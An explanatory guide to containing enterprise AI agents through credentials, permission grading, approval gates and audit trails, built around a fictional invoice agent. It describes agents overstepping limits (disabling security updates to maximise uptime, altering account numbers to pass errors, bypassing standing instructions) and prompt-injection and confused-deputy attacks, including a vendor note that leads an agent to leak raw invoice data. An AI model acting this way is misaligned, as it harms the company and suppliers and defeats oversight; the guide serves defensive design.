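# Containing AI agents in enterprise systems: credentials, access controls, rate limits and audit trails

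## What an enterprise agent is and why its behaviour is hard to predict

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools, such as a mail client, a web browser or a database connection. Companies use agents for office work like sorting support requests, preparing reports and entering invoices. Some agents work only during a conversation with a person. A persistent agent keeps running with no user present, either on a schedule or in response to events, typically the arrival of new mail.

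Containing such an agent means limiting the damage it can do to the company's mail, money and records. Most of the methods are older than language models. IT departments have long restricted what an employee's account can open, capped how fast a program can send requests, and logged both. These limits also work on agents, up to a point, because an agent must use the same mail servers and databases as everyone else. When they fall short, it is usually because of how an agent selects its next action.

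### The agent loop

At a fictional company, suppliers send their invoices to a shared mailbox. A persistent agent, called the invoice agent, reads the mailbox, fills in a form on a supplier portal (a website where the company and its suppliers confirm each bill) and writes an entry to the ledger, the database of what the company owes and has paid.

Each run starts with a trigger. When a new message arrives, the mail system notifies the harness, the ordinary program around the model. The harness passes the model its inputs and runs or refuses its tool calls, which are structured requests to do something such as open an attachment or write a database row. It first assembles a text containing the company's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the new message and any notes from earlier runs. The model reads this text and outputs a first step, usually a tool call. The call is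 a few lines in a fixed format, and the harness, not the model, turns them into a real request to the mail server.

The result, in this case the text of the invoice, goes back into the model's input, and the model chooses its next action. It may look up the supplier, then search the ledger for an earlier entry with the same invoice number, then open the portal form. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the job is done or the harness ends the run, for instance after a maximum number of steps. The agent may also save notes to memory for later runs, such as that one supplier prints the order number in the footer or that another always bills in dollars, so its decisions in those runs depend partly on what it saved earlier.

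The Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describe the same parts in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Their diagram of an agent has a language model at the centre, with external tools, data sources, memory and planning around it.

The invoice agent has the following workload. All the figures are illustrative and come from no real company.

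| | Per 8-hour day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 120 | 15 |
| Tool calls (10 per invoice) | 1,200 | 150 |
| Ledger entries (one per invoice) | 120 | 15 |
| Invoices above €5,000 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Supplier requests to change bank details | 1 | |

This averages one tool call every 24 seconds over an eight-hour day. A clerk could check any one of these calls, but nobody will check all 1,200. Most of the risk probably comes from the calls in the two smallest rows. A wrong entry for a €40 stationery bill costs little, whereas a wrong bank account for a supplier can divert every later payment until somebody notices.

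### Agents in ordinary use

Anyone with a business subscription can set up something similar. OpenAI launched workspace agents in ChatGPT as a research preview on 22 April 2026, and its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) date their general availability to 22 May. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an employee describes a job in ordinary language, and ChatGPT helps to define the steps, connect the tools and test the result. The agent has memory and runs in the cloud, either on a schedule or in response to requests in Slack, a workplace chat service.

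OpenAI's accounting team uses one of the company's own agents for work similar to the invoice agent's. The agent prepares parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations, along with workpapers containing the inputs and control totals a reviewer needs. OpenAI says the agent finishes in minutes but gives no error rate for it.

Another program can also start a workspace agent through an API (an interface by which programs call one another). According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the calling program receives only an acknowledgement, with no identifier for the run and no way to fetch the agent's answer through the API. A company that starts its agent this way has to look elsewhere to learn what the agent did.

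OpenAI has expanded the range quickly since then. The same OpenAI release notes record that from 25 August a new Gmail message could start a task in ChatGPT if an administrator had switched the feature on, and that from 29 September a whole team could maintain recurring tasks together. In November OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that keep working between conversations. According to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator's copy of OpenAI's announcements, enterprise workspaces would have dots by default from 18 November unless an administrator opted out. A company can therefore acquire persistent agents without anyone deciding to deploy them. The names may well change again. In April OpenAI planned to let customers convert their custom GPTs, an older kind of tailored chatbot, into workspace agents, but by September it was steering them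 towards plugins instead.

In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures rely on respondents' own descriptions of their employers, and "scaling" can mean different things.

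*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when larger employers are given more weight. The survey covers AI of any kind, not agents in particular. The two surveys are compatible if large companies account for most of the use, and both suggest that they do.

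The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Month-end accounting is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive. On a strict reading, the invoice agent doesn't qualify either, because it writes to the ledger and handles mail about bank details. Companies are evidently using agents for such work anyway, which makes the quality of the limits on those agents more important.

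### Why the next action is hard to foresee

Companies automated invoice entry long before agents existed, first with scripts and later with form-filling robots that click through the same screens as a clerk. In both cases a programmer writes down every step and every branch, such as sending the invoice to a person if the amount field is empty. A script can be wrong, and it tends to break when somebody redesigns the form, but a reviewer can list its possible actions before anyone switches it on. For example, a script with no line that sends mail will not send mail unless someone breaks into the system.

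The closest equivalent for an agent is the list of its tools, but that list determines much less of its behaviour. If the invoice agent has eight tools, it could make ten calls in 8<sup>10</sup> different sequences, slightly more than a billion, even before counting variations in the supplier, the amount or the wording of a reply. Nearly all of those sequences are nonsense that the model would never produce, but no document states which ones it will produce. The choice comes from a network with billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read as a set of rules, and it depends on everything in the model's input at that moment, including text that outsiders wrote.

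An agent may also take different steps when it is given the same invoice twice. Most models choose their output with some randomness, and the agent's memory or its model may have changed since the last run. Between 29 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI began rolling out three new models to its enterprise customers: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Terra. A month of good behaviour under one model is some evidence of how the agent will behave under its successor, but it is weaker evidence than a month of good behaviour from a script that nobody has edited since.

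An agent may do harm through error, as when it misreads a smudged €1,100 on a scanned invoice as €7,100 and enters that amount. It can also be manipulated by what it reads, chiefly through prompt injection, in which the model follows text in that material as if it were an instruction. Or it may pursue its goal by means nobody approved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots.

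These causes can look identical in the ledger. A wrong account number is the same string of digits whether the agent misread it, a fraudster supplied it, or the agent altered it to get past an error message on the portal. If the agent has no power to change bank details, the company need not guess which of these causes it will face. An investigation afterwards does have to identify the cause, because the remedies differ. Better scans, for example, do nothing about fraudsters. Investigators will have to reconstruct what the agent read and in what order it acted.

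### The basic security terms

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether the requester is allowed to do what they ask. An employee who signs in with a password and a code from her phone has authenticated, but whether she can then open the payroll file is a matter of authorization. Many companies handle authentication with single sign-on (SSO), a company login service that confirms a user's identity to many applications. The employee doesn't need a separate password for each application, and the company can block her sign-ins from one place on the day she leaves.

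A program has no phone on which to receive a login code, so it commonly authenticates through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. It also carries an access token, a time-limited digital credential that it presents to a service with each request. Usually, anyone who holds the token can use it. The token's scope is the kinds of action it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. On 13 August 2026, OpenAI introduced service accounts with scoped access tokens for automated jobs in Codex, its coding agent. The access tokens that other programs use to start workspace agents permit only operations on workspace agents.

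The standard rule for deciding how wide a scope should be is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of a short list of design principles that security engineers still use. They applied it to programs as well as to people.

The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the benefit of this rule with a hypothetical case. A company sets up an agent to install software patches and, for convenience, lets it write anywhere in the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply the latest patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. If its account had been able to write only to the software folders, the request to clean up the logs would have failed, however innocently the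 insider worded it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a script. A programmer can read a script's code and note what access each line needs. The access an agent needs depends on the steps it takes, which nobody knows beforehand, so it is always tempting to grant a little extra in case it gets stuck. In another of the directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment.

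Complete mediation, another principle on Saltzer and Schroeder's list, requires a check on every access to every object. The directorate warns against software that checks an agent's entitlements only when the agent starts. With a persistent agent, that software may be relying on a check made weeks earlier.

A rate limit caps how many operations a service accepts in a given time. A cap somewhat above the invoice agent's 15 ledger entries an hour (an illustrative figure, like the rest) would not affect an ordinary day's work, but would cut short a faulty loop that writes the same entry over and over. An audit trail is a protected record of who did what, when and on whose authority. The protection matters because a log that the patch agent can delete is of little use in an inquiry into that agent.

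### Instructions and permissions

The invoice agent's standing instructions might include the sentence "Never change a supplier's bank details." This is worth including because current models follow plain instructions most of the time, and developers train them to give a company's standing instructions more weight than a stranger's email. But the model receives the instruction as text in the same input as the invoice, the covering message and yesterday's notes. All of that text influences the next output, and nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will follow the instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

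Software outside the agent enforces the agent's permissions. Suppose the invoice agent's database account can add ledger entries but cannot alter supplier records. If the model produces a tool call to replace a supplier's account number, the harness passes the call to the database, which checks the agent's rights and returns an error, as it would for a clerk with the same rights. The database never receives the prompt, so no wording in the prompt can change the result of this check.

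The harness can also enforce limits with a policy check, in which ordinary code outside the model allows or refuses a single tool call. This is useful where the database's own permissions are too coarse. A database can typically stop an account from accessing a table, but it may have no setting that restricts the account to invoices from known suppliers.

Products can blur the difference between an instruction and an enforced limit, because both may start out as an English sentence. The builder of a workspace agent can write "only send mail to addresses at our own company" in the agent's instructions, where it is a request. The builder can also enter the same sentence in the settings of the email connection. According to OpenAI, the software then generates a rule from the sentence for the builder to review, and that rule restricts the email action itself. The builder should read the generated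 rule closely, because it is what takes effect.

OpenAI also acknowledges that these constraints limit what the agent can ask a connected application to do, but do not filter what the application sends back. For example, a builder can block mailbox searches for the word "confidential", but a permitted search for something else can still return a message that contains it.

Permissions also have a weakness, because they are too coarse to express an instruction such as "If two invoices look like duplicates, keep the earlier one." So a company will want permissions (or policy checks) to block whatever must never happen, and instructions for how to do the rest. The hard cases are the actions that the agent must be able to take to be useful. The invoice agent has to write to the ledger 120 times a day, and a permission that lets it enter €1,100 also lets it enter €7,100.

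## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

If a company lists the actions an agent may take before it issues any credential, it can request only the permissions those actions need and leave the rest switched off. If it starts by connecting the agent to everything it might need, each connection brings a bundle of actions that a vendor chose. A mail connector that can read messages can often delete them too, so the agent may be able to delete mail even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

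The list should describe actions as an accountant would, and these don't always correspond to tools. Entering €40 for stationery and entering €40,000 for a machine are the same tool call with different amounts, but a finance manager would want to hear about only the machine. Conversely, the invoice agent writes a ledger entry and fills in a portal form for each invoice, and those two calls carry out one decision.

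### Grading the actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to judge, because nobody can list in advance what an agent will do. A cautious company can start by assuming that the agent will eventually take every action open to it, and judge each action only by how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it.

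It also helps to ask whom an action affects. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, classified agents' tools partly by whether an action stays within the user's own environment or also reaches other people, money or the physical world. A company can correct its own ledger, but it can't take back an email that a supplier has already read. People seem to apply this test instinctively. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets a coding agent work without asking his permission but resumes reviewing its actions himself when the work affects other teams.

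The grades then put each action into one of four classes. The harness runs an *allowed* action at once. For a *drafted* action, the agent prepares a text and stops, and a person edits it and sends it from their own account. An *approved first* action waits at an approval gate until a person accepts or rejects it, and the harness then runs exactly what the person accepted. The agent has no permission to take a *forbidden* action and cannot get it by asking. Drafting suits letters, where the wording matters and a person should be responsible for it, while approval suits entries with a few fields that a person can check against a document.

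For the invoice agent, the table might look like this. The amounts and frequencies are illustrative, as before.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Who is affected | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers and earlier entries | Low | Nothing to undo | The company | Allowed |
| Save a note to memory | Low at first, but it can affect many later invoices | Yes, once somebody notices | The company | Allowed |
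| Enter an invoice of up to €5,000 in the ledger and portal (108 a day) | Moderate | Usually, until the payment goes out | The company, one supplier | Allowed |
| Enter an invoice above €5,000 (12 a day) | High | Usually, until the payment goes out | The company, one supplier | Approved first |
| Answer a supplier's question | Moderate | No | One supplier | Drafted |
| Request a change to a supplier's bank details (1 a day) | High, because it redirects every later payment | The record yes, the money often not | The company, one supplier | Approved first |
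| Write directly to supplier records | High | Partly | Any supplier | Forbidden |
| Release a payment | High | Rarely | The company, its bank, a supplier | Forbidden |
| Delete mail or ledger entries | High, because it destroys evidence | Only from a backup | The company, its auditors | Forbidden |

Bank details appear twice because the agent may prepare a change to them but not make it. If a person accepts the request, a separate program writes the new number using its own account, and the agent's account never gains write access to supplier records.

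The €5,000 threshold misses invoices above it that the agent misreads as below it. If the agent reads €7,100 as €1,100, the entry goes through without review, whereas the opposite error would send it to a person, who would check the scan. A fraudster who knows the threshold will send a bill just under it, such as €4,900. Policy checks can catch some of these cases, for example by comparing each amount with the purchase order, or by sending a supplier's second invoice of the day to a person whatever its size. Even so, 108 invoices just under the threshold would add up to almost €540,000 in a day without anyone's approval, so the company also needs a cap on the daily total.

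Rules of this kind will sometimes conflict. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order for resolving them, in which the harness applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sends any remaining action to a person. An action that nobody thought to list therefore doesn't run by default.

### Whether agents should do consequential work at all

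In guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out much of this table. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

In the rest of their procurement scenario, the agent manages purchase approvals and vendor correspondence, and other agents come to trust its outputs over time. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's broad access. The attacker modifies contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted identity. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this agent a confused deputy, a program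 that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

The directorate blames excessive privileges and weak identity controls. An auditor would probably notice first that one agent both dealt with the vendors and approved the payments. Under the long-standing rule of separation of duties, whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. The guidance recommends applying this rule to agents, with separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". It suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents running on the same model may well miss the same problems, though, so a second agent is a weaker check than a second person.

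For the invoice agent, separation of duties also means that the agent must have no access to the approval step. If the approver accepts large invoices by replying to an email, an agent that can send mail may be able to write the approval itself. A supplier could also try to fake an approval by adding "approved by the finance director" to a covering letter. Approvals belong in a separate application where the approver signs in and the agent has no account.

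The guidance also says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval, which is probably its most useful rule. If an email convinces the agent that a new bank account is routine, the agent will probably also see no need to ask anyone. A policy check can send every bank-detail request to a person, whatever the email says. Some products do let the agent decide. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework supports escalation when the agent's own confidence falls below a threshold. It is reasonable to use this as an additional trigger for approval, but a poor choice to rely on it alone.

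Companies that use agents for consequential work make a different case. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* describes BNY, a bank that moves $2.5 trillion a day and has nearly 140 "digital employees", each with a login, an employee number and a human supervisor. One repairs addresses on cross-border payments, for example by working out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. Checks that took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80 percent. BNY had tried scripted robots before, but they needed so much upkeep that "the humans were effectively doing two jobs instead of one", says Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in its operations.

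BNY is more careful in practice than its slogan suggests. Its payments agent submits each corrected payment for a person to review, and another agent that answers client enquiries queues its drafts for a human manager. In the table above, the first action counts as "approved first" and the second as "drafted". BNY ignores the advice to stick to low-risk tasks but follows the advice on human approval. Microsoft says the agents are trustworthy because their scope was deliberately kept narrow.

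Quora gives AI agents more freedom, according to *Ramp rolls out AI agents*, a press release on Finextra for the expense-software company Ramp. Quora's finance manager, Richard Gobea, says his team used to review every transaction by hand, but now the agents "take the first pass and flag what actually needs our attention". The agents work from company policies and can approve low-risk expenses themselves. If they also judge which expenses are low-risk, the arrangement is close to what the Five Eyes agencies advise against.

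How much an agent's errors matter depends on the action. Ramp's *AP agent processes invoices* reports that the October 2025 version of the company's invoice agent filled in 85 percent of accounting fields correctly the first time. If the fictional company's agent did equally well and filled in one such field per invoice, 18 of the day's 120 invoices would need correcting. Wrong cost codes are a nuisance that a clerk can fix at the end of the month, but the same error rate for account numbers would be a disaster.

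The evidence on both sides is thin. The agencies argue from hypothetical scenarios, and the companies' stories come from firms that sell the software and measure speed rather than losses. Governments also differ. A month after the Five Eyes guidance, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a standard for agencies that deploy agents (DTA, 2026). The agency accepts that different uses need different levels of control, and looks forward to agents that collect all the information staff need to approve applications. The invoice agent's table follows the same compromise, with the agent preparing nearly everything but completing alone only actions that would do little harm if wrong and can usually be reversed.

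### How an approval gate works

The gate is part of the harness. Suppose the model outputs a call to enter an invoice for €12,400. The harness detects that the amount exceeds €5,000, stores the complete call, and places a request in the approver's queue. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with other invoices. If the approver accepts, the harness runs the stored call. It must not have the model generate the call again, because the second version might differ from the one the approver read.

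The approver should see the exact action: the supplier, the amount, the invoice number and the account the money will go to. These must come from the stored call, since a summary such as "routine invoice from a known supplier" is the agent's description of its own work. The approver also needs the source, meaning the original email and the scan, which the harness should fetch from the mailbox itself. (An attacker can still write the email to deceive the approver as well as the agent.)

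*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system must check again if any details change after the review. A common technique is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if any character of the content changes, at approval and check that it still matches before running the call. The hash should also cover attached files. Otherwise the agent might rewrite report.csv after the approver has agreed to send it. Each approval should also work only once, so that a faulty loop can't reuse it.

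*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveys 15 products and research designs and finds that some tie approval to the tool in general instead of the particular command. Under such a system, a person who approves a €6,000 bill could also be giving the invoice agent permission to write any ledger entry.

A persistent agent raises two further problems. The approver may be asleep when a request arrives, so the system has to treat silence as a refusal and hold the request until morning. The agent may also try another route after a rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting people specify whether they are denying one action or ruling out an entire approach. For example, an approver who rejects a €9,000 invoice because the goods never arrived also needs to stop the agent from recording it as two entries of €4,500.

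An exact description of the action may not be enough for an approver to judge it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are fine, and the file name looks harmless. The approver can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

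Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each person 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
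| The exact details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the overall trend supports showing reviewers the restriction and the history. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test with two small language models, an automatic monitor that tracked the origin of each file did better. It cut the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other, but also stopped four harmless runs in each case. Where software can check a rule like "summary totals only", it should do so before a person sees the request.

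### Approval settings in ChatGPT workspace agents

OpenAI's workspace agents have a built-in approval gate, and an app's write actions default to "Always ask". Depending on the app, the agent's builder can switch this to "Never ask" or use "Custom approval" to treat specific write actions differently. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), administrators separately choose which apps and actions are available in the workspace, and they can restrict the values an action accepts for every agent at once.

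The four classes map fairly directly onto these settings. An administrator switches off the forbidden actions. The builder leaves the actions that need approval on "Always ask" and sets the allowed ones to "Never ask". For drafts, the builder can give the agent an action that saves a message without sending it, if the mail app offers one.

The €5,000 threshold is harder to implement. Custom approval can be set by action but not by amount, and a constraint on the amount would block a large invoice instead of passing it to a person. The company could write its own connector to the ledger with two actions, one that accepts only amounts up to €5,000 and one for larger amounts, and require approval only for the second.

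These settings can also change over time. Apps gain new actions, and OpenAI advises administrators to decide whether those actions become available automatically or wait for a review. If they become available automatically, the agent could take actions that nobody has graded. Colleagues with editing rights can configure supported apps and publish new versions of an agent, so the company should check whether they can also loosen the approval settings. They will be strongly tempted to do so for a scheduled agent, because nobody is there at night to answer its approval requests. OpenAI also recommends that administrators set the rules for review, approval and rollback before broadly rolling out agents that write to outside systems.

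### Approval fatigue

All of this assumes that the approver is paying attention. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates "consent fatigue". It compares this to attacks in which a criminal sends repeated login prompts to someone's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks for approval too often can get its users into the same habit, even without an attacker.

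The best published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do object when there is something substantial to consider.

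Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing human prompts with the automated check. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the fall in refusals. Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

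Other studies find similar behaviour. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65 percent became more lenient and 35 percent stricter. The study's analysis of how much effort reviewers put into their comments suggests that habit is a likelier explanation for the leniency than well-earned trust in better code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do.

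Yan tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions that the agent asked them about. Some of those actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Even so, the second group had mostly postponed its decisions and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. A finance department that marks every row of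 its table "approved first" would be making the same mistake.

Reviewers with the plainest display in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, roughly three times the share in Anthropic's test. The two studies used different tasks and participants, and half of all requests were unsafe in the Hossain study, compared with a single prompt in Anthropic's. An accounts department may see a fraudulent invoice once a month, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably the better guide.

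NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy, where a person agrees to a course of action once instead of confirming each step. Anthropic's figures on plans suggest that people would read these more carefully than requests to confirm single steps. The invoice agent does much the same job every time, so its flight plan is essentially the table of actions, and the finance manager should approve that table as carefully as any invoice.

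### Budgeting the approver's time

Approving all 120 ledger entries at one minute each would take a person two hours a day. Approving only the 12 large invoices and the bank-detail request would take 39 minutes, even at three minutes each. At 15 invoices an hour, a person approving everything would also reach the fiftieth prompt after about three hours and twenty minutes, instead of seeing only 13 prompts a day.

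The 39 minutes (again illustrative) are a minimum. Three minutes is enough to read a bank-detail request, but not to phone the supplier on a number the company already has on file, which is the check most likely to expose a fraud. Answering suppliers' questions takes extra time, although a clerk would otherwise write those replies from scratch. Somebody should also look at a sample of the 108 small entries, and ten a day at one minute each would bring the total to 49 minutes.

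The company then has to check whether approvers are really reviewing the requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a request. If someone accepts each large invoice within four seconds, the agent is in effect acting alone, even if the table lists large invoices as needing approval. The same paper recommends planting materially wrong requests and blocking them from running even if the approver accepts them. Reviewing one planted invoice a week would take three minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of consecutive approvals.

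These checks matter most when the company wants to give the agent more freedom. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends doing this in stages and continuously evaluating the agent to decide when to expand its access and when to reduce it. The fictional company might begin with a person approving every entry for ten working days, which would cover 1,200 invoices and take 20 hours. If the approvers found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.25 percent, by a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). That would be about one wrong entry every four days among the small invoices, which most companies could accept.

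An approver who has stopped reading the invoices will find no errors even if the agent makes them, so the company should plant invoices with deliberate errors from the first day. If the approvers miss those, a clean record is little evidence that the agent is reliable. When the vendor replaces the model, the company has good reason to require approval for small invoices again for a while.

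## Giving the agent an identity and credentials

The mail server, the portal and the ledger can enforce the table of actions only if they can distinguish the agent from everyone else, because each system permits or refuses a request based on the identity behind it. To stop the invoice agent from releasing payments, the company has to give it an identity without the right to release them and make sure it can't sign in as anyone else.

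### Three ways to sign in

Suppose Ines, an accounts clerk, uses an invoice agent. If she types her password into its settings, the agent has a borrowed login. With delegated access, she keeps her password to herself, and the agent acts for her within her permissions. With application access, the agent has its own identity, and an administrator grants it permissions directly.

| | Whose permissions apply | What the log shows | When Ines leaves |
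|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | All of Ines's | Only Ines | The agent stops, unless somebody keeps her account open for it |
| Delegated access | The overlap between Ines's permissions and the scopes granted to the agent | Ines and the agent | The agent can no longer act for her |
| Application access | The agent's own | The agent | The agent keeps running, perhaps with nobody in charge of it |

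Borrowed logins are popular because they take a minute to set up. In its *Back to the Future* post, NIST describes them as a common way of giving agents access, but says they make it hard to hold anyone accountable, especially for financial transactions. The ledger's log would show Ines as the author of all 120 entries a day, whether she or the agent typed them (the figure is illustrative, like the others for this agent). The agent could also read her private mail. Running the agent on her laptop under her user account has much the same effect, even if she never shares her password.

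The choice between delegated access and giving the agent its own permissions is less obvious. Compass Security recommends delegated access where possible, and Microsoft advises administrators to use application permissions sparingly because they can reach across a whole organisation. In Microsoft's example, an agent that schedules meetings for Alice with delegated access can manage only her calendar. Delegated access also prevents the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets an agent to use access that they don't have themselves. For example, if an agent with wide access of its own answered employees' questions, an employee could ask it for payroll figures that she isn't allowed to open.

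The invoice agent, however, usually works for the company rather than for any one employee. Delegated access would tie it to somebody's account, and the finance manager's would be a poor choice because she can release payments. Application access with a short list of permissions is better for entering invoices. When Ines asks the agent to find something in her own mailbox, it should switch to delegated access.

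### A delegated request, step by step

Most business software handles delegation through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. Suppose Ines asks the invoice agent, in a chat window, to find a supplier's message about a disputed bill. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out the exchange that follows in its own login service:

1. Ines signs in to the chat application through SSO. The login service gives the application an access token that names Ines and is valid only for the agent's software.
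2. The chat application passes this access token to the agent's software.
3. The agent's software proves its own identity to the login service, using its own credential, and receives a second credential that stands for this particular agent.
4. The agent's software presents both and asks for permission to read mail. The login service checks that they belong together, then issues a new access token for the mail service. It represents Ines and also identifies the agent's side as the party acting for her.
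5. The harness sends the request to the mail service with the new access token attached. The mail service checks it and returns the message.

The agent can't forward the access token from the first step, because every access token has an audience, the one service that should accept it. A thief who copies the access token for the mail service therefore can't use it on the ledger. *Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, likewise requires an MCP server to reject access tokens meant for any other server and not to pass them on.

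The exchange also gives the company a second opportunity to refuse access. For example, Ines may be allowed to read the payroll file while no agent is. The login service can apply that rule when the agent requests access, and the model has no part in the exchange or the decision.

Many consumer products show the user a consent screen at this point. Agents in Microsoft's system can't show one, so an administrator has to approve the delegated permissions in advance. Ines therefore doesn't see a prompt she would probably accept without reading, but one administrator's decision covers every employee who uses the agent.

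### The same agent at two in the morning

Suppose the harness starts a scheduled job at 2 a.m. to compare the day's 120 ledger entries with the portal. Ines is asleep, so the agent's software has no user access token to exchange. As before, it presents its own credential and receives one that represents the invoice agent. It then exchanges this for a ledger access token that names only the agent. The ledger checks the agent's permissions and answers the request.

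This version lacks two protections. First, no employee's permissions cap what the agent can do, so if an administrator grants it too much access, Ines's narrower permissions won't limit it. Second, the login service can't ask for a code from a phone. Microsoft notes that when an agent uses its own identity, the only available response to a suspicious sign-in is to block it.

A company could instead run the job under delegated access with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens after the user has gone. Microsoft supports this for background work. It makes sense for an assistant that sorts Ines's own mail overnight. For the ledger, it would produce overnight entries that appear to be authorised by Ines, and the job would fail after she resigned. The agent's developers also can't count on getting a refresh token, because under the Model Context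 Protocol specification the authorization server, which issues the access tokens, may not grant one.

### What single sign-on adds

In both versions, the company's own login service issues the access tokens, so the company can enrol and block its agents in one place, as it does with its employees. It can also set rules there for all agents, such as refusing tokens to any agent that starts behaving oddly.

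This works only for connections that pass through the login service. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a gap that most companies already have. When one application wants a user's data from another, it usually asks the other application directly. Both sign the user in through the login service (SSO), but the connection between them bypasses that service, which has no record of it. If Ines connected the invoice agent to a supplier portal in this way, blocking her at the login service might not cut the connection.

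They propose routing such requests through the SSO service. The agent's application would request a signed statement from that service that Ines may connect the two applications, then present it to the portal's authorization server. That server would still determine which access token to issue, if any. The company would get a list of connections and could turn each one on or off.

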